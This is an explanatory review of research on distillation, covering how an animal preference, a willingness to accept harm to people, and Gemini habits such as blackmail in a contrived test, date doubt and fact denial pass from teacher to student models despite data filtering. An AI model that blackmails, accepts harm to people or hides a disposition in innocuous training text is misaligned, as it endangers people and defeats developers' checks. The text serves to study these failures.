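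The researchers removed any passage or continuation that mentioned an animal. They measured the trait as the probability of "bear" after prompts such as "My top pick for favorite animal is the". Each student had a control whose teacher had trained on similar documents without animals.

After only about 5,000 continuations, the preference had transferred for every animal tested. Every student gave its target animal a higher probability than the control did, and the median increase ranged from 9 to 31 percentage points depending on the animal and model. The preference also transferred between models with different starting parameters, so the shared starting parameters assumed in the theorem of Cloud and colleagues are sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

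Unlike the misalignment experiments, this study varied the text source and the KL measure separately. Students trained on either their own continuations or those from real documents, with either forward or reverse KL. All four combinations transferred the preference. In further tests with forward KL, training on real text transferred the preference about as much as training on the student's own text. This agrees with the result for fixed student text, though here the student's text was compared with real documents, not with text written by the teacher.

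How strongly a teacher favoured bears only imperfectly predicted how much of that preference its student would acquire. Teachers trained on documents that mentioned bears at the start favoured them about as much as those trained on documents that mentioned them at the end, but passed on far less of the preference. Documents written in the first person produced the most biased teachers and the least transfer. A developer who measures only the teacher's behaviour could therefore misjudge what the student will learn.

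Tang and colleagues also investigated how the preference transfers. Even when the student writes about something else, full-distribution matching exposes it to the teacher's probability of writing "bear" at that point. To test whether this mattered, they used forward KL on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed 43 animal-name tokens from the comparison. Transfer fell sharply, but some remained when the teacher and student came from the same model.

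Much of this apparently hidden transfer therefore came from the teacher's open preference for the word itself, which filtering the text can't remove. Sampled-token scoring prevents this because the student doesn't receive the teacher's probabilities for words it didn't write. But in Askin and colleagues' experiments, misaligned teachers changed their students through sampled-token scores alone, so hiding the rest of the distribution isn't enough to stop a harmful disposition from spreading.

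## Harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers, and the habits of Gemini

In their misalignment experiments, Askin and colleagues started each student from the same model as its teacher. Subliminal learning usually fails when teacher and student come from different base models, but developers often distil across model families. Tang and Yen tested whether a teacher's willingness to risk harming people would reach students from other families when the teacher gave only correct answers to science questions. They call this kind of transfer "imprinting".

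### Two versions of one teacher

The training material was 22 short first-person scenarios, each stopping at a decision and having two endings. In one scenario, a planned change carries a two percent chance of injury. The narrator delays the change until the risk is gone in the harm-avoiding ending, and decides that two percent is low enough to proceed in the harm-accepting one. One copy of Qwen3-32B learned the harm-avoiding endings and another learned the harm-accepting ones.

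The method comes from latent adversarial training. The algorithm first searches for a small change to the model's activations that makes the unwanted ending more likely. It then trains the model to produce the wanted ending with that change still in place.

A third copy, the control, learned 22 neutral choices, such as whether to give distances in metres or feet. A pilot had shown that a control was necessary. The pilot's teachers learned to agree or disagree with statements, and a control trained on unrelated statements showed 68% of the increase in harm acceptance when the models answered directly, so most of the apparent effect came from the format.

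ManagerBench, the main test, puts the model in charge of an operation and gives it two options. For example, an AI that runs a delivery fleet can keep its current routes or halve delivery times with a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Harm avoidance is the share of scenarios in which the model avoids the harmful option. A second score, control pragmatism, is the share of scenarios in which the model pursues its goal when only property is at risk, so a model that avoids every kind of loss scores low on it.

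| Version of Qwen3-32B | Harm avoidance | Control pragmatism | Harmful requests answered (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.6% | 92.3% | 4.5% |
| Harm-accepting | 24.9% | 97.8% | 5.5% |
| Harm-avoiding | 56.3% | 87.0% | 5.0% |
| Control | 48.6% | 91.9% | 5.5% |

Training moved the harm-accepting teacher by 26 points and the harm-avoiding one by only 6. All four versions refused harmful requests about equally often, so a developer who tested only refusal would not have noticed a difference.

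### Correct answers to the same questions

The teachers answered 16,364 science and mathematics questions with worked reasoning. Tang and Yen kept the 6,943 questions that all four versions had answered correctly at least once, and took each teacher's first correct answer. The three sets of answers used for training, from the original, harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers, therefore covered the same questions and reached correct conclusions. They contained no harmful requests or refusals.

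Three students from other base models then learned from these answers by SFT. The table gives their harm avoidance, and the last column is the value for the harm-avoiding teacher's student minus the value for the harm-accepting teacher's student.

| Student | Before training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
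| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.1% | 18.9% | 34.2% | 15.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 |

Each student moved in its teacher's direction compared with a student of the original Qwen3-32B, but the Ministral and Granite students of the harm-accepting teacher still ended up slightly more harm-avoiding than they started. Answers from the original Qwen3-32B raised harm avoidance by 10 to 21 points, and most of that rise disappeared with the harm-accepting teacher. A developer who compared Granite only before and after distillation would have seen a small improvement in harm avoidance.

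The harm-avoiding teacher transferred, in part, a general reluctance to accept losses. Its Qwen2.5-7B student pursued the goal in 85.4% of the property-only scenarios, compared with 95.3% for the harm-accepting teacher's student. The students did not rank consistently on two tests of refusing harmful requests.

The tendency also appeared, less clearly, when students used tools. In PropensityBench, an agent's proper tool keeps failing and the agent can switch to a harmful one. When the harmful tool had an openly harmful name, Granite's harm-accepting student used it in 74.7% of the scenarios where it called any tool, and the harm-avoiding student in 68.1%. Which Granite student had the higher rate depends on how one scores unfinished scenarios.

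Transfer from another teacher family was weaker. Tang and Yen made the same two versions of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, which differed by 27 points. The students trained under these two teachers differed by 13.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.0 for Ministral and 0.3 for Granite. The cause is unknown.

### Teacher text compared with teacher scores

In the on-policy version, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite wrote their own answers to the same 6,943 questions, and a fixed teacher scored only those answers. Granite and its teacher split text into different tokens, so the algorithm compared matching chunks of text.

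Tang and Yen's first attempt failed because it credited each token with the scores of later tokens. This rewards stopping early, a problem MiniLLM's length normalization is meant to prevent, and the average answer shrank from 449 tokens to 6 within 125 updates. They then credited each token only with its own score.

| Student | SFT gap, first run | SFT gap, mean of three runs | On-policy gap, mean of three runs |
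|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 23.2 | 7.4 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 19.6 | 9.1 |

The first SFT run happened to give the largest gap for both students, so comparing averages is fairer. On average, the gap was still two to three times as large with SFT as with on-policy distillation. The teachers themselves differed by 31.4 points. SFT passed on 62 to 74% of that difference, compared with 24 to 29% for on-policy distillation.

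The on-policy gap came mostly from the harm-accepting teacher. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28.4% of scenarios after training under that teacher, 35.5% under the original teacher and 35.8% under the harm-avoiding one. That may be because the harm-avoiding teacher differed little from the original.

The two training runs differed in much more than who wrote the text, so their results don't establish that a teacher's text transfers a disposition better than its scores do.

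| | SFT | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Teacher's answers, correct ones only | Student's answers, right or wrong |
| What the teacher supplies | The token it wrote | Its probability for the student's text |
| Answers processed | About 13,900 | About 13,900 |
| Updates | About 870 | 217 |
| Learning rate | Peak of 0.0001, then declining | 0.00001 |

The SFT and on-policy students had the same questions, number of passes and number of trainable parameters, but different amounts of training. With the optimiser used here, the learning rate roughly sets how far one update can move a parameter. Summed over the whole run, this limit was about 20 times as large for the SFT students as for the on-policy students.

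Settings such as the learning rate can matter more than the source of the text. When Piskorz and colleagues raised the learning rate fivefold, students lost between 11.2 and 14.0 points on older abilities, up from at most 1.3, whichever model had written the text. Average accuracy varied especially widely for students trained with reverse KL, from 35% to 72% depending on the learning rate and the source of the text. Tang and Yen used a single on-policy configuration and did not tune it.

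The on-policy run was strong enough to change the students, however. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on held-out science questions rose from 37% to about 54%, close to the 55 to 58% it reached with SFT. (Granite's accuracy fell in every on-policy run, by 0.6 to 10.9 points.) So the Qwen student gained about as much skill with either method but acquired much less of the disposition on-policy. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the difference between the methods is real, though a disposition may take longer to transfer than a skill. In Tang and colleagues' animal-preference experiments, on-policy transfer kept growing after the first 5,000 samples, and the medians peaked at 16 to 43 points with 20,000 to 60,000 samples.

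Askin and colleagues found the opposite order, but they tuned the learning rate for each method, and their students shared a starting model with the teacher. The advantage they found for on-policy training also disappeared on mathematics problems, which are more like these science questions than requests for advice are. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. The on-policy runs do show that a teacher's scores can pass a tendency to a student from another model family, even if the student never sees the teacher's text.

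### Two percent of the tokens

Correct answers to physics questions seem to leave little room for a teacher's attitude to injuries. To find where that attitude might appear, Tang and Yen gave both teachers the same prefix at every position in each answer and recorded each teacher's most likely next token. A divergence token is the most likely token for the teacher that wrote the answer but not for the other teacher. For example, if the harm-accepting teacher writes that heat is "spread" through a metal bar where the harm-avoiding teacher would have chosen "distributed", then "spread" is a divergence token.

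About 2% of positions met this definition. The most frequent divergence tokens were articles, punctuation and formatting marks, and none of the forty most frequent for either teacher related to harm or safety. A developer also could not find divergence tokens with a list of words, because "how" was one in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the other teacher's.

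Tang and Yen then repeated the SFT but left these positions out of the loss. As a control, they left out the same number of random positions.

| Positions left out | Gap, Qwen2.5-7B | Gap, Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 23.5 |
| Random | 27.1 | 26.1 |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 | 9.5 |

For Granite, the divergence tokens accounted for more than half of the effect. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is less certain, because retraining that student on the full answers with different random seeds gave gaps from 18.7 to 27.7. A clear difference remained in both students, so the other 98% of tokens must also account for some of the effect. Accuracy on science questions hardly changed.

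### Rewriting the answers

Having another model paraphrase the answers might remove the tendency if it lies partly in word choice. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models rewrite all three teachers' answers, and again kept only the questions where every version was still correct. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student was still more harm-avoiding than the harm-accepting teacher's student.

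One reason is that paraphrasing left much of the signal in place. When Qwen2.5-7B paraphrased the text, 63 to 66% of the words from divergence positions became divergence tokens again in the new text, compared with 6 to 12% of randomly chosen words.

Rewriting the teacher's answers also had its own effect on the student. Training Qwen2.5-7B on answers from the original teacher, which had no special training, lowered its harm avoidance by 14.5 points when Ministral had rewritten them and raised it by 18.6 points when Granite had. That 33-point difference is larger than the gap between the two specially trained teachers' students. Granite was less harm-avoiding than Qwen2.5-7B, so a developer could not have predicted the direction of the change from the rewriter's own score.

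### Training the tendency away

Tang and Yen also tried to correct the students after distillation. They tried SFT on 5,000 safe replies from a public data set, and two versions of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. General DPO used pairs from the same data set, and targeted DPO used 5,000 new pairs resembling ManagerBench. The table shows harm avoidance.

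| Further training | Qwen2.5-7B: original teacher, harm-accepting teacher | Granite-4.1-8B: original teacher, harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6%, 31.0% | 44.7%, 28.1% |
| SFT on safe replies | 3.1%, 3.5% | 7.6%, 4.1% |
| General DPO | 52.1%, 39.3% | 72.5%, 65.5% |
| Targeted DPO | 54.0%, 38.9% | 62.6%, 55.0% |

After SFT on safe replies, harm avoidance nearly vanished, and all four students complied with at least 60% of HarmBench's harmful requests. The reason is unclear.

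Both kinds of DPO raised harm avoidance, but the harm-accepting teacher's students still avoided harm less than the harm-avoiding teacher's students. The gap matters less in practice for Granite, because general DPO made even its harm-accepting student safer than the harm-avoiding teacher's student had been before DPO. The Qwen2.5-7B result is more worrying. After general DPO, its harm-accepting student looked safer on HarmBench, a refusal test, where it complied with only 4% of requests compared with 7% for the original teacher's student, but it still chose the harmful option more often on ManagerBench.

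Changing the data before distillation worked better for Qwen2.5-7B. When half the answers came from the original teacher, the student's harm avoidance rose from 31.0% to 47.4%, statistically indistinguishable from the rate for a student taught only by the original teacher. For Granite, three quarters of the answers had to come from the original teacher.

### Three habits of Gemini

Tang and Yen gave their teachers a tendency on purpose, whereas Google DeepMind has studied habits that its Gemini models acquired unintentionally. Its *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with only pretraining and SFT scored similarly to the finished models on tests of alignment, refusal and cheating at programming tasks. Most safety-related behaviour in these models therefore seems to be in place before reinforcement learning begins, though the team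 doesn't extend this claim to other model families.

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* found that deleting the SFT examples that various detection methods had flagged for a broad behaviour often did less to remove that behaviour than deleting examples at random.

To find out why, Google DeepMind followed three habits of Gemini 3 Flash:

- **Date confusion.** Asked to summarise documents dated 2026, the model doubts that it is really 2026.
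- **Blackmail.** In a highly contrived workplace test, the model blackmails someone.
- **Negative emotion.** The model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the SFT collection of Olmo 3, an open model. They used the same prompts each time and varied the source of the replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one set, the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote one each, and the fourth set contained the replies Olmo 3 was originally trained on.

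Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the student learned from replies written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it learned from Olmo's. Students of Kimi and GLM also tended to follow their teachers' rates. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, and after that it hardly mattered which model wrote the replies. This pattern would not occur if the student took on a single "Gemini personality" as a whole.

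The researchers also count the results as evidence against subliminal learning, because the teacher and student had different starting parameters. But Tang and colleagues found that an animal preference could pass between models with different starting parameters, which weakens that argument.

It is also uncertain how unusual these habits are. A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's post reported a quick test in which outputs from Google's open Gemma models expressed doubt about the date, but not much more than a Qwen model's did.

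### Replacing replies and deleting prompts

Date confusion depended on the 734 prompts where a reply mentioned a date, and blackmail depended on the 540 prompts where a reply involved role-play. Google DeepMind changed only these of the 10,000 prompts.

| Replies to the selected prompts | Replies to all other prompts | Habit in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
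| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Almost unchanged |

Between 5 and 8% of the prompts were enough to create or remove a habit, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. The researchers suggest that once the clearest examples are gone, related behaviour in the remaining replies can still teach the habit. They suspect that Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, which could show in many replies unrelated to blackmail.

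The comparison is not quite even, because replacing a bad example also shows the student what to do instead. After deletion, the student has no direct guidance for such prompts and must extrapolate from Gemini's other replies.

Blackmail spread more easily than date confusion. In random mixtures, date confusion rose steadily with Gemini's share of the replies, while a smaller share was enough to raise the blackmail rate. The blackmail rate rose even with 89 Gemini replies, less than 1% of the data, all to prompts that one of the models had refused.

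### Open models and the on-policy question

Similar experiments on open models reproduced much of this. Gemma 4 31B blackmails in nearly every run of a version of the same test. SFT on Gemma's replies to 20,000 of Olmo's prompts raised the blackmail rate of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super from about 5% of runs to 26%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, while replacing Gemma's replies to those prompts with a Qwen model's cut it to 9%.

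Blackmail did not transfer to every student. Qwen3.5-9B-Base blackmailed in at most 1% of runs after training on Gemma's replies, and Llama-3.2-3B in at most 3%. The Llama model was probably too small to handle the scenario. The Qwen model did engage with it, so its low rate is harder to explain.

Unlike in the Gemini study, the student here acquired some negative emotion from its teacher, but the effect was weak. Qwen3.5-9B-Base learned from an older Gemma model's replies after a filter had removed any with a trace of distress. It still averaged 0.68 on a ten-point scale of negative emotion, higher than a student with a Llama teacher. A stricter filter that removed twice as many replies lowered the score only to 0.63.

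The third trait was denying facts that the Chinese government censors. A Qwen teacher denied about 44% of such facts, and training raised its Llama student's rate from 1% to about 35%. Filtering could hardly help, since only 4 of the 20,000 replies touched on sensitive Chinese topics. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model lowered the student's rate to about 5%.

All these experiments used SFT. Tang and Yen and Askin and colleagues found that related dispositions also pass through on-policy distillation, but nobody seems to have tested date confusion, blackmail or political censorship this way. Deleting examples might also fail in on-policy distillation, as it did when Askin and colleagues filtered out their students' harmful replies. The on-policy equivalent of replacing replies would be to have a second teacher grade only the role-play prompts. Developers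 who distil from several teachers already route prompts by subject, so they could try this with little extra work.
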